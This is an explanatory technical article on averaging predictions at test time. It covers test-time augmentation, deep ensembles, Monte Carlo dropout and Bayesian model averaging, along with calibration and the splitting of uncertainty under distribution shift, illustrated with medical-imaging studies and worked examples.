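# Averaging predictions at test time to handle uncertainty under distribution shift

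## Distribution shift, uncertainty and predictions from a fixed model

A trained machine-learning model, such as a neural network that classifies images, turns an input into a probability for each possible answer. Normally the model runs once per input. To average predictions at test time, the user runs it several times, on altered copies of the same input or with different plausible values for its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and averages the resulting probabilities. This technique matters most when the test data differ from the training data, because a single run is then often wrong, often with no sign of the error in its output.

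### A change of scanner

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 slides of breast tumour tissue from one Stockholm hospital on each of five machines. The tissue stayed the same, so any change in a model's output came from the scanner. They tested 14 image encoders, large networks that convert an image into a list of numerical features, and trained small classifiers on each encoder's features to predict tumour grade and three routine biomarkers. The training slides came from a separate public collection.

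The AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, stayed largely similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities changed. The same slide could receive a higher probability of high-grade cancer when scanned on one machine than on another, so a fixed cut-off at 0.5 would flag different patients depending on the scanner. The probabilities were nearly identical for two scanners of the same make and model.

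This is a covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the relation between input and correct answer, p(y|x), does not. A tumour has the same grade whichever machine photographs it, and a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, contrast covariate shift with label shift, where the classes look the same but occur in different proportions, as when a clinic sees a higher proportion of sick patients than the training set contained.

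Real data tend to mix the two. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, trained simple classifiers of white blood cells on one dataset and tested them on three others. On held-out images from the first dataset, the classifiers' macro-F1 (an accuracy score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones) was between 0.98 and 0.997. On the other datasets it fell by 34 to 72 percent. Site and stain differed along with the scanner, so the fall can't be attributed to the scanner alone.

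### Why the network stays confident

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top answer. Ideally, confidence would drop when accuracy drops, but for several reasons it often doesn't.

Part of the trouble lies in how a classifier produces probabilities. The network computes a score z for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

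p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax uses only the differences between class scores, and no output stands for "unlike anything in the training data". *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that can answer only "cat" or "dog" and receives a picture of a bird. If the bird's features fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, the softmax puts most of the probability on "cat".

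The effect becomes extreme far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that networks that compute piecewise linear functions, a very common family, almost always give high-confidence predictions there. Once an input is far enough out along a line, the gap between two scores generally keeps growing with distance, and the softmax turns this growing gap into a probability near 1.

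A rescanned slide is not that far from the training data, so other explanations probably matter more for everyday shifts. One is that networks rely on cues that happen to work in the training set. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) describes networks that misclassify vehicles from image noise when the shape would have given the right answer. Such a cue can strongly favor the wrong class. Training adds to the overconfidence because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing the probabilities it assigns to the correct classes closer to 1. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed networks overfitting in this way as training went on.

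However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image models are underconfident on ordinary data, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. Across all the architectures they tested, shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. Older models that were already overconfident became more so, while underconfident models could become better calibrated even as their accuracy fell.

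### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a scan is too coarse to show the feature that separates two grades, more training slides of the same quality will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. It arises when images come from a scanner absent from the training set, and adding training images from that scanner would reduce it.

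Entropy, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers. For two classes, a 50/50 prediction has entropy 0.693, a 90/10 prediction has 0.325, and a completely certain prediction has zero.

With several predictions for one case, entropy can roughly separate the two sources of uncertainty. If two networks both answer 50/50, their average is also 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693, and each network alone has the same entropy. If one network instead gives "malignant" 99 percent and the other gives it 1 percent, the average is still 50/50, with an entropy of 0.693, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.056. The remaining 0.637 comes from their disagreement. By convention, the average entropy of the single predictions counts as aleatoric uncertainty and the remainder as epistemic.

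There is some reason to doubt this convention. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to each mean several different quantities. They argue that the disagreement term only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. They also object to treating a model's uncertainty as a measure of its accuracy. If two networks have learned the same misleading cue, they agree, so the disagreement term is near zero even though both are wrong.

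### Measuring whether confidence is deserved

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Among predictions made with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

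ECE = Σ_s (n_s / N) · |accuracy_s − confidence_s|

As an invented example, a classifier chooses between two answers for each of 100 slides. Its confidence is 0.95 on 60 slides and 0.70 on the other 40. With scanner A, it gets 57 of the 60 right (95 percent) and 28 of the 40 (70 percent). Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is zero. With scanner B, its confidences are the same, but it gets only 45 of the 60 right (75 percent) and 24 of the 40 (60 percent). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are now 0.20 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16.

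Low ECE does not make a forecast useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a model which returns the overall frequency of each class, for every case, has perfect calibration and tells the user nothing. For that reason most studies also report at least one proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, Σ_k (p_k − y_k)², where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. Negative log-likelihood is −ln p(correct class). For both, lower is better. (Ovadia and colleagues divide the Brier score by the number of classes, so values from different papers are not always comparable.)

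The invented classifier scores as follows, beside a forecaster that answers 50/50 every time on slides of which half are malignant:

| Forecasts | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, scanner A | 85% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.363 |
| Classifier, scanner B | 69% | 0.16 | 0.473 | 0.751 |
| Always 50/50 | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

On scanner B the classifier is still far more accurate than a coin flip, but its negative log-likelihood is worse. Most of that loss comes from fifteen errors made at 95 percent confidence. Each has a loss of −ln 0.05, about 3.0, compared with 0.05 for a correct answer at the same confidence. The Brier score has an upper limit, so confident errors affect it less. Both scores mix calibration error with classification error, as *Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) notes, so a better score does not by itself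 show that the classifier is better calibrated.

Measured values can be much worse than 0.16. In Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell study, the average ECE rose from 0.004 on the home dataset to 0.35 on the others. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, the temperature, chosen on held-out data. A temperature chosen on the home dataset only reduced the ECE from 0.35 to 0.32. One chosen with the correct labels of the new dataset reduced it to 0.07, but a hospital with a new scanner seldom has those labels. Hekler and colleagues found that, for one recent model, temperature scaling raised ECE above its uncorrected value on heavily corrupted images, by 0.034 at the worst of five severity levels.

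Choosing a calibration method by its results on familiar data is unreliable under distribution shift. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods on familiar medical images and again on shifted ones. For most of the models tested on retinal photographs, the correlation between the two rankings was near zero or negative.

### Three meanings of "reducing uncertainty"

Papers on averaging often report that it reduces uncertainty. This can mean less random variation in the prediction, a more confident prediction, or confidence that matches accuracy. A method can achieve one of these while making another worse.

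Reducing random variation keeps a prediction nearly the same from run to run and across versions of the input. This is useful because a diagnosis should not depend on a slight rotation of the slide, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Thiringer and colleagues measured how often a classifier gave the same slide the same label on all five scanners. For the biomarker HER2, an encoder trained only on everyday photographs gave rather consistent labels but was poor at telling positive from negative cases. Only 8.8 percent of the tumours were HER2-positive, so a classifier that labels nearly every slide "negative" would be almost perfectly consistent across scanners.

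A more confident prediction has lower entropy, but a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate if its logits are scaled up. For example, with two classes, logits of 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 0.73. Multiplying both logits by five raises that probability to 0.99 but leaves the ranking of the classes, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. *EVA-0* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a real hazard, because a procedure that minimizes entropy can succeed by inflating the logits while learning nothing about the task.

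A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, and calibrating it may require lowering its confidence. When Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to an overconfident network, its predictions became more uncertain, as measured by entropy, but also better, as measured by negative log-likelihood.

Averaging can make predictions less variable and less confident without making them better calibrated. Suppose one run gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. The second run favours "benign", so the two confidences are 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.8 on average. The mean prediction is 0.6 for "malignant", which is less confident than either run and will vary less than a single run would. Whether it is better calibrated depends on how often such cases turn out malignant. Averaging has corrected overconfidence if 60 percent of them do, but has made the model underconfident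 if 80 percent do. The second outcome is a real possibility for the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues describe.

### What counts as a fixed model

The methods covered here do not change any weights at test time. They include test-time augmentation (several transformed copies of one input), deep ensembles (several separately trained networks) and Monte Carlo dropout (one network run several times with random units switched off). *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time learning, which changes the model's state, from test-time scaling, which uses extra computation on a case without any lasting change to the model. Averaging predictions from a fixed model is a form of test-time scaling.

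Test-time adaptation methods, which have a large literature of their own, alter the model. The best-known, Tent, takes gradient steps on the weights to lower the entropy of the model's predictions on unlabelled test data. Xiao and Snoek warn that if shift has already made those predictions wrong, each step can reinforce the mistake, so that errors accumulate.

A milder approach keeps the learned weights fixed and uses a batch of test cases to recompute the normalization statistics, the means and variances with which a network rescales its internal features. The prediction for one patient then depends on which other patients are in the batch. Sharma and Tapadiva tried a version of this on their blood cell data. It helped when all cell types were equally common, but lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when one type dominated, as it does in real blood.

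Two methods from 2026 keep adapting as test data arrive, although they resemble averaging in that they compute no gradients. Wang and Wang's *FOZO* (2026) freezes the weights and adds adjustable vectors, called prompts, to the input. It shifts the prompts in random directions, compares the resulting losses using only forward passes, and updates the prompts accordingly. EVA-0 applies a similar procedure to the weights, using two forward passes per case, and averages the two outputs to form its prediction. Both methods carry their changes over to later cases, so the order of the cases can affect their predictions. With a fixed model, order makes no difference apart from any randomness in the runs.

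Using fixed models can still take a lot of computation. A deep ensemble needs no training at test time, but it requires training several networks beforehand, while test-time augmentation requires only one. Gawlikowski and colleagues rate both as computationally demanding to run, because every prediction takes several forward passes, and an ensemble must also keep several networks in memory.

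## How the averaged predictions are computed

Test-time augmentation and averaging over models both take the mean of several lists of probabilities, but they produce those lists differently.

### Making the views

A view is one transformed copy of a test input. The augmentation policy is the set of transformations that makes the views, with their strengths and weights. With N views, the prediction is

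p̂(y|x) = (1/N) Σ_i p(y | T_i(x), w)

where T_i is the i-th transformation and w stands for the trained weights, which are the same in every run.

Krizhevsky and colleagues already averaged predictions at test time with the 2012 network that made deep learning popular in computer vision. They cut five patches of 224 × 224 pixels from each test image, mirrored each patch, and averaged the softmax outputs over the ten results. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) quote this procedure in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* and note that most later papers mention theirs only in passing. Averaging nevertheless became a standard way to evaluate image classifiers, as Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) note in *Greedy Policy Search*.

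Many policies are fixed lists of transformations. Shanmugam and colleagues' standard policy combines two flips, five crops and three scales to make 30 views. Their expanded policy makes 128 views from eight on/off operations and twelve adjustable ones at ten strengths each. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) use the eight orientations of a square (four rotations, each with and without a mirror flip) for microscope images of tissue, which have no right way up. Other policies draw the transformations at random, for example by choosing a new crop position for every view.

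Reusing the transformations from training isn't always best at test time. Molchanov and colleagues tried this with an ImageNet classifier that had trained on a rich mix of colour and shape changes. Simple scalings, crops and flips gave higher accuracy, even with many views.

Every policy depends on its transformations not changing the correct answer. Mirroring a picture of a dog meets this condition, but turning a "6" upside down makes it a "9". The network must also be able to handle the altered image. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) adds the assumption that the average prediction over transformed copies should be close to the prediction for the clean input. If the transformations push the network's output in one direction, adding more views only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

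At the other extreme, averaging can bring no gain. Chen and colleagues included a network whose architecture guarantees nearly the same output for all eight orientations, and its average gain from test-time augmentation over four datasets was 0.00 percentage points.

### Mapping segmentations back

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so if a lesion lies on the left and the user flips the scan horizontally, the network marks it on the right. Averaging that output with the original one would show a lesion on both sides, each at about half the probability. The user therefore has to flip the output back before averaging.

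Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, derive this step from a model of how a scan comes about. They treat the observed image X as an ideal image X₀ that has undergone an unknown spatial transformation T_β and picked up noise e:

X = T_β(X₀) + e

Nobody knows the true β and e for a given scan, but one can state which values are plausible. A fetal brain can lie at any angle in a two-dimensional slice, so Wang and colleagues let the rotation angle vary uniformly over the full circle. They model the noise as Gaussian. Run number n draws one β_n and one e_n, subtracts the noise, undoes the transformation, runs the network f, and applies the transformation to the output:

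y_n = T_βn( f( T_βn⁻¹(X − e_n) ) )

The view here is T_βn⁻¹(X − e_n), and T_βn is the inverse of the transformation that made it. In general, any transformation that moves the input's pixels must be reversed on the output. Brightness changes and added noise don't move pixels, so they don't need to be reversed.

Mapping the outputs back to the original image works only for reversible transformations such as flips, rotations, scalings and shifts, and Wang and colleagues restrict their spatial transformations to these. Once mapped back, all N outputs line up, and each pixel takes the label that most runs gave it. If the output is continuous, the user takes the mean instead.

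### Combining views without labels

Suppose a classifier sees three views of a slide and gives "malignant" probabilities of 0.45, 0.98 and 0.40, the first for the unaltered image. These invented numbers are enough to make the common rules disagree:

| Rule | "Malignant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image only | 0.45 | benign |
| Mean probability | 0.61 | malignant |
| Mean logit | 0.75 | malignant |
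| Mean weighted by confidence | 0.68 | malignant |
| Majority vote | 1 vote of 3 | benign |
| Maximum per class | 0.98, against 0.60 for "benign" | malignant |

The mean probability weights all views equally. The mean logit averages the scores before the softmax, which gives a very confident view more influence because a probability near 1 corresponds to a very large difference between logits. Weighting each view by its confidence also favours confident views, but less strongly. A majority vote ignores confidence, so two views that slightly favour "benign" outweigh one that is nearly certain of "malignant". The maximum takes the highest probability for each class across views. These values may not sum to one, and unless the user rescales them, the final confidence is that of the most confident view.

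The best rule depends on whether the network's confidence on a view indicates that its prediction is correct. If shift has made the network confidently wrong on some views, the mean logit and the maximum give those views the most influence, while majority voting counts every view equally. In practice, voting seems to discard too much information. Chen and colleagues compared the rules on four datasets of tissue patches, using 15 image encoders, nine of them pretrained on tissue images. The average gains from mean logit and mean probability were within 0.01 percentage points of each other. Confidence weighting was slightly worse, and majority voting lost about 30 percent of the gain.

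Small models that read an image and write text produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the user can average the next-token probabilities over all views, choose a token, and repeat. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared the plain mean with a mean that gives low-entropy views more weight, a majority vote, and using only the most confident view. Both kinds of averaging did consistently better than voting. ZERO and MTA, two methods for models that match images with text, select or weight the views without labels.

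### Rules fitted on labelled data

Weighting all transformations equally can be wasteful, since some reliably help and others mostly add errors. One can measure the difference on labelled validation images that the network did not train on.

Greedy policy search (GPS), from Molchanov and colleagues, uses the labels to choose the views. It starts by drawing a pool of about 1,000 candidate transformations, each a short chain of image operations. The network runs on every validation image under every candidate, and the algorithm stores the probabilities. It then builds the policy from nothing. At step t it tries each candidate s in turn, computes the average that would result,

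((t − 1)/t) · p_current + (1/t) · p_s

and adds the candidate that gives the best score. It stops when the policy has the desired length. With the 5,000 validation images that Molchanov and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the preparation takes about five million forward passes. The selection itself needs none, because it only averages stored numbers.

Molchanov and colleagues score each candidate set of views by its log-likelihood after temperature scaling. Averaging changes how confident the predictions are, so a good set of views can get a poor plain log-likelihood because of a miscalibration that a single temperature would correct. For one of three networks on CIFAR-100, searching with the rescaled score gave an accuracy of 82.2 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for the plain log-likelihood. Using accuracy as the score gave only 81.2 percent,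 because accuracy on a validation set is too noisy to guide hundreds of small comparisons. For another network, the two likelihood scores tied. A set of views chosen this way may still need a fitted temperature before its probabilities are usable.

Shanmugam and colleagues keep all the views and learn how much weight to give each. AugTTA has one weight θ_m per transformation and sums the weighted logits, Σ_m θ_m z_m(x), before the softmax. ClassTTA has a separate weight for each pair of transformation and class, so a crop can have a large weight for one kind of flower and almost none for another. They fit the weights to the validation labels by gradient descent and keep the network fixed. With 30 views and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, AugTTA has 30 weights and ClassTTA has 30,000. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest AugTTA when labels are scarce.

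All these rules can change a correct answer into a wrong one. Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, therefore designed a method that changes the confidence and never the predicted class. Their V-ATTA learns one weight per type of transformation, combines the views into a prediction p̂, and blends this with the prediction p₀ for the unaltered image:

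p = (1 − ω) p₀ + ω p̂

The upper limit for ω comes from the validation data. For each test case, the algorithm starts at that limit and lowers ω in steps of 0.01 until p and p₀ have the same top class. M-ATTA, a larger version, has a separate weight for each class.

In the slide example, p₀ gives "malignant" 0.45, and the two transformed views average 0.69 with equal weights. If the limit for ω is 0.6, the blend would be 0.594, which changes the answer to "malignant". The algorithm therefore lowers ω to 0.20 and returns 0.498. The answer stays "benign", but its confidence falls from 0.55 to 0.502. If the slide is malignant, the lower confidence is a sensible warning, but the answer is still wrong because V-ATTA is designed to keep the original answer and so can't correct errors.

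Conde and colleagues combine logits, which many commercial products do not output. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) rewrote V-ATTA and AugTTA to work on probabilities alone. Their own method, DualTTA, gives each transformation its own weight and lets the predicted class change when the combined views give a clearly more confident prediction than the original.

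The mean, the vote and the maximum can be computed without labels, but GPS, AugTTA, ClassTTA, V-ATTA, M-ATTA and DualTTA require a modest number of labelled cases. Conde and colleagues used 1,000 images, and Le and colleagues used about 2,000 CT scans per task. The more serious requirement is that the labelled cases resemble the test cases. Shanmugam and colleagues state this as an assumption of their method, and it may fail under distribution shift. For example, weights fitted on one scanner can favour views that happen to work for that scanner's contrast. A hospital with labelled images from a new scanner could fit new weights, but it could also use those labels to fit a new temperature, which needs only one forward pass per case.

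### The Bayesian model average

Averaging over weights starts from the observation that training data rarely determine a network completely. Many weight settings fit the data about equally well and disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Bayesian statistics assigns each setting w a probability given the training data D, called the posterior:

p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w)

The likelihood p(D|w) measures how well w fits the data, and the prior p(w) states how plausible w was beforehand. The Bayesian model average is the prediction over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

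p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|D) dw

Suppose only three weight settings exist, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to "malignant". The Bayesian model average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.65. The MAP solution, the single most probable setting, gives 0.9. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as replacing the whole posterior with a single spike at the MAP solution. This replacement is harmless when the probable settings all agree on x, but it loses information when they disagree.

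A real network has millions of weights, and nobody can compute the integral exactly. Nearly all methods replace it by a mean over J sampled settings:

p(y|x, D) ≈ (1/J) Σ_j p(y|x, w_j)

This formula omits the posterior probabilities because more probable settings should appear more often among the samples. The methods differ in how they obtain the w_j.

### Where the sampled weights come from

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling from the true posterior. It treats a weight setting as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is −ln p(w|D), so that probable settings lie in the valleys. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the posterior in the long run. In its standard form, each small step needs a gradient over the whole training set. This takes far too much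 computation for routine use with large networks, so researchers mostly use the method as a reference. Wilson and Izmailov combined 200 separate chains of samples to solve a small one-dimensional problem almost exactly.

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. Near the MAP solution, it approximates ln p(w|D) by a quadratic function, which makes the posterior a Gaussian:

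p(w|D) ≈ N(w_MAP, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of −ln p(w|D). Where this function curves sharply, the data constrain a weight tightly, so its samples vary much less than where the function is flat. A full H for a network with 12 million weights would have 144 trillion entries, so practical versions keep only part of it, such as the diagonal or the block for the last layer.

SWAG instead gets its Gaussian from the training run. It continues training for a while with a fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a good region, and records their mean and spread. At test time, it draws new weight settings from a Gaussian with that mean and spread.

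Monte Carlo dropout needs the least preparation. Many networks are trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each step to prevent overfitting. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input repeatedly, and averages the results. Each random pattern of missing units amounts to a different weight setting, and Gal and Ghahramani, who proposed the method in 2016, interpret these settings as samples from an approximate posterior. However, a posterior should narrow as data accumulate, whereas the dropout rate is usually a constant that the user picks. For that reason, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell argue in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) that dropout is better understood as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

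Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which average the predicted probabilities of M networks with equal weight. The networks have the same design, but each starts from different random weights and sees the training examples in a different random order. The suggested default is M = 5. Older ensemble methods train each member on a random resample of the data, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made their networks worse. A resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, and random starts already produce enough variety. The original method also includes an optional step of training on slightly perturbed inputs.

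Deep ensembles use very few samples compared with the other approximations, but spread them widely. A network's training loss has many separate low regions, called basins, and the standard Laplace approximation, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout each draw samples from around a single trained network. Wilson and Izmailov argue that weight settings within a basin often compute nearly the same function, so each additional sample adds little to the average. Settings from different basins compute more varied functions. In their one-dimensional problem, an ensemble of 50 networks came close to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference. A method that fitted one simple distribution to the posterior was extremely overconfident in the gaps between the training points, and drawing more samples from it hardly helped.

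MultiSWAG combines deep ensembles with SWAG. It trains several networks from different initializations, fits a SWAG Gaussian around each, and draws 20 weight settings from each Gaussian.

### What the averages cost

The table gives rough costs for typical settings. "Run" means a full training run.

| Method | Prior training | Weights to store | Forward passes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation, 8 views | none beyond the existing model | one network | 8 |
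| Monte Carlo dropout | one run, with dropout | one network | one per sample, often dozens |
| Laplace approximation | one run, then the curvature | one network and the curvature | one per sample |
| SWAG | one run, slightly extended | the mean weights and their spread | one per sample |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 runs | 5 networks | 5 |
| MultiSWAG, 5 starts | about 5 runs | 5 means and spreads | 100 |
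| BatchEnsemble of 5 | one run, often a longer one | little more than one network | 5 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | far more than any other method | every retained sample | one per retained sample |

The costs multiply when one combines the families. Five networks with eight views each need 40 forward passes for a single case.

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, saves memory by letting the members share most of their weights. Each layer has one common weight matrix W, and member m multiplies it entry by entry with a matrix built from two short vectors:

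W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate networks need five million weights. BatchEnsemble needs one million shared weights and 2,000 more per member, or 1.01 million in total, but still computes five predictions. The method in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) shares every layer except the last and adds a training term that pushes the last layers to differ from one another. Most of the computation then happens once per case, and this was the fastest of the methods that Klein compared on small embedded processors. With both methods, mistakes in the shared weights affect every member.

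Test-time augmentation can use fewer forward passes if only uncertain cases get the extra views. Chen and colleagues run each tissue patch once and add the other seven orientations only if the entropy of the first prediction exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at a quarter of the maximum possible entropy, 21 percent of the patches in the largest dataset received all eight views, for an average of 2.5 passes per patch instead of 8. For the models pretrained on tissue, this preserved about 85 percent of the gain in accuracy. A much lower threshold sent 46 percent of the patches through all eight views and kept the full gain, at 4.2 passes per patch. The full gain for these models was only half a percentage point, so even 2.5 passes may not be worthwhile. The method also misses errors when the first prediction is wrong but confident, which is common under distribution shift.

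### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. In their account, a Bayesian model average assumes that one of the candidate models is true and represents uncertainty about which one. As data accumulate, the average reduces to a single model. An ensemble combines several models into a more powerful one, which can be an advantage when none of them is true. They also point out that even an exact Bayesian model average has no guarantee of robustness under distribution shift.

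Wilson and Izmailov reject the contrast between deep ensembles and Bayesian model averaging. Combining models can create something that no single candidate could express, but the members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and are trained on the same data. As data accumulate, they should therefore converge on one solution, just as a Bayesian model average does. Wilson and Izmailov judge a method by how closely it approximates the integral, and on their test problem the supposedly non-Bayesian ensemble came closer than the conventional Bayesian method. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) also classifies deep ensembles as an approximate Bayesian method and sets out the assumptions this requires.

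The difficulty with that view is the equal weighting. Suppose two basins fit the data equally well, but random starts end up in the first one nine times out of ten. A large ensemble will give the first basin 90 percent of the weight, whatever its posterior probability. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, put the matter in terms of an optimization over probability distributions Q on the weights:

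minimize ∫ ℓ(w) dQ(w) + λ · D(Q, P)

Here ℓ is the training loss and D measures how far Q departs from a reference distribution P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, λ is 1, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), the unique solution is the Bayesian posterior with P as the prior. Without the second term, every mixture of equally good solutions is optimal, so the objective does not determine how much weight each should have. Ordinary deep ensembles are trained without this term. Wild and colleagues conclude that an ensemble becomes Bayesian only if its members train jointly, with a term that keeps them apart.

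Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by using the data to choose the prior, a procedure known as empirical Bayes. They choose a prior that makes the training data as probable as possible, which can be any prior that puts all its mass on weight settings with the highest possible likelihood. These settings all fit the data equally well, so applying Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the posterior equals the prior. If every member of a deep ensemble has reached the maximum likelihood, a prior that gives each member equal probability meets this condition, and the ensemble's average is an exact Bayesian model average under that prior.

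The mathematics is correct, but the result is weaker than the word "exact" suggests. The prior is built from the finished ensemble, so it already reflects what the ensemble learned from the data before Bayes' rule is applied. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors could be called too strong, since they make Bayesian inference trivial. The result also doesn't show which of the infinitely many optimal priors gives good uncertainty estimates. And it requires every training run to reach the global maximum of the likelihood, whereas real training often stops early or penalizes large weights.

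The two results are compatible because Wild and colleagues fix the prior in advance, while Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues learn it from the data. Someone who thinks a prior must come before the data will consider deep ensembles a useful approximation at best. This choice of interpretation does not change an ensemble's predictions or establish whether they are good on shifted data.

### Splitting the uncertainty

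The disagreement part of the entropy, which by convention counts as epistemic, has a formula of its own. For M predictions p_m with mean p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

The last term, the disagreement, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prediction and the mean. It is zero if all the predictions are the same and grows as they differ more.

When the output is a quantity rather than a class, the variance splits in a similar way. Each network returns a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The formula for the variance of an ensemble in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) can be rearranged as

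σ² = (1/M) Σ_m σ_m² + (1/M) Σ_m (μ_m − μ̄)²

Suppose two networks estimate a tumour's diameter as 20 and 26 millimetres, each with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres. The averaged prediction is 23 millimetres. The average of the two networks' variances is 4, and the variance between their estimates adds 9, because each estimate is 3 millimetres from the mean. The total variance is therefore 13, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.6 millimetres.

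Both identities hold for any set of predictions, but whether the disagreement term can be called "epistemic" depends on the set. Networks trained from different starting points can disagree where the training data doesn't determine the answer. Samples from around a single network can show only the part of this uncertainty that appears near that network, so the disagreement term may be small just because the method sampled too narrow a range of networks.

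### What variation across views measures

Wang and colleagues interpret the variation across views as aleatoric uncertainty. In their model of image acquisition, the observed scan is one of many that could have arisen from the same anatomy, and the spread of the predictions shows how much they depend on chance differences in position and noise. They measure this spread by the entropy of the predicted labels. If 15 of 20 runs label a pixel "tumour", the entropy is that of a 75/25 split, or 0.56.

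Entropy computed from the predicted labels misses some uncertainty. If all 20 runs give "tumour" a probability of 0.51, every label is the same and the entropy is zero, even though each run gave a probability of 0.49 to it not being a tumour. Computing the entropy from the mean probabilities avoids this problem.

The word "aleatoric" is also questionable. Aleatoric uncertainty should persist with more training data of the same kind, but variation across rotated views can shrink as a network learns to ignore rotation. The predictions of the histology network with built-in symmetry hardly vary across the eight orientations, even though its slides are no less ambiguous than those given to other networks. Variation across views seems better described as the network's sensitivity to the chosen transformations, which partly reflects poor image quality and partly gaps in what the network learned.

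Chen and colleagues tested whether this sensitivity predicts a change of label after averaging. For each tissue patch, they measured how far the network's internal features moved across the eight orientations. This movement predicted label changes only slightly better than chance, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The distance of the original features from the boundary between the top two classes was a much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.95, and the entropy of a single prediction reached 0.93.

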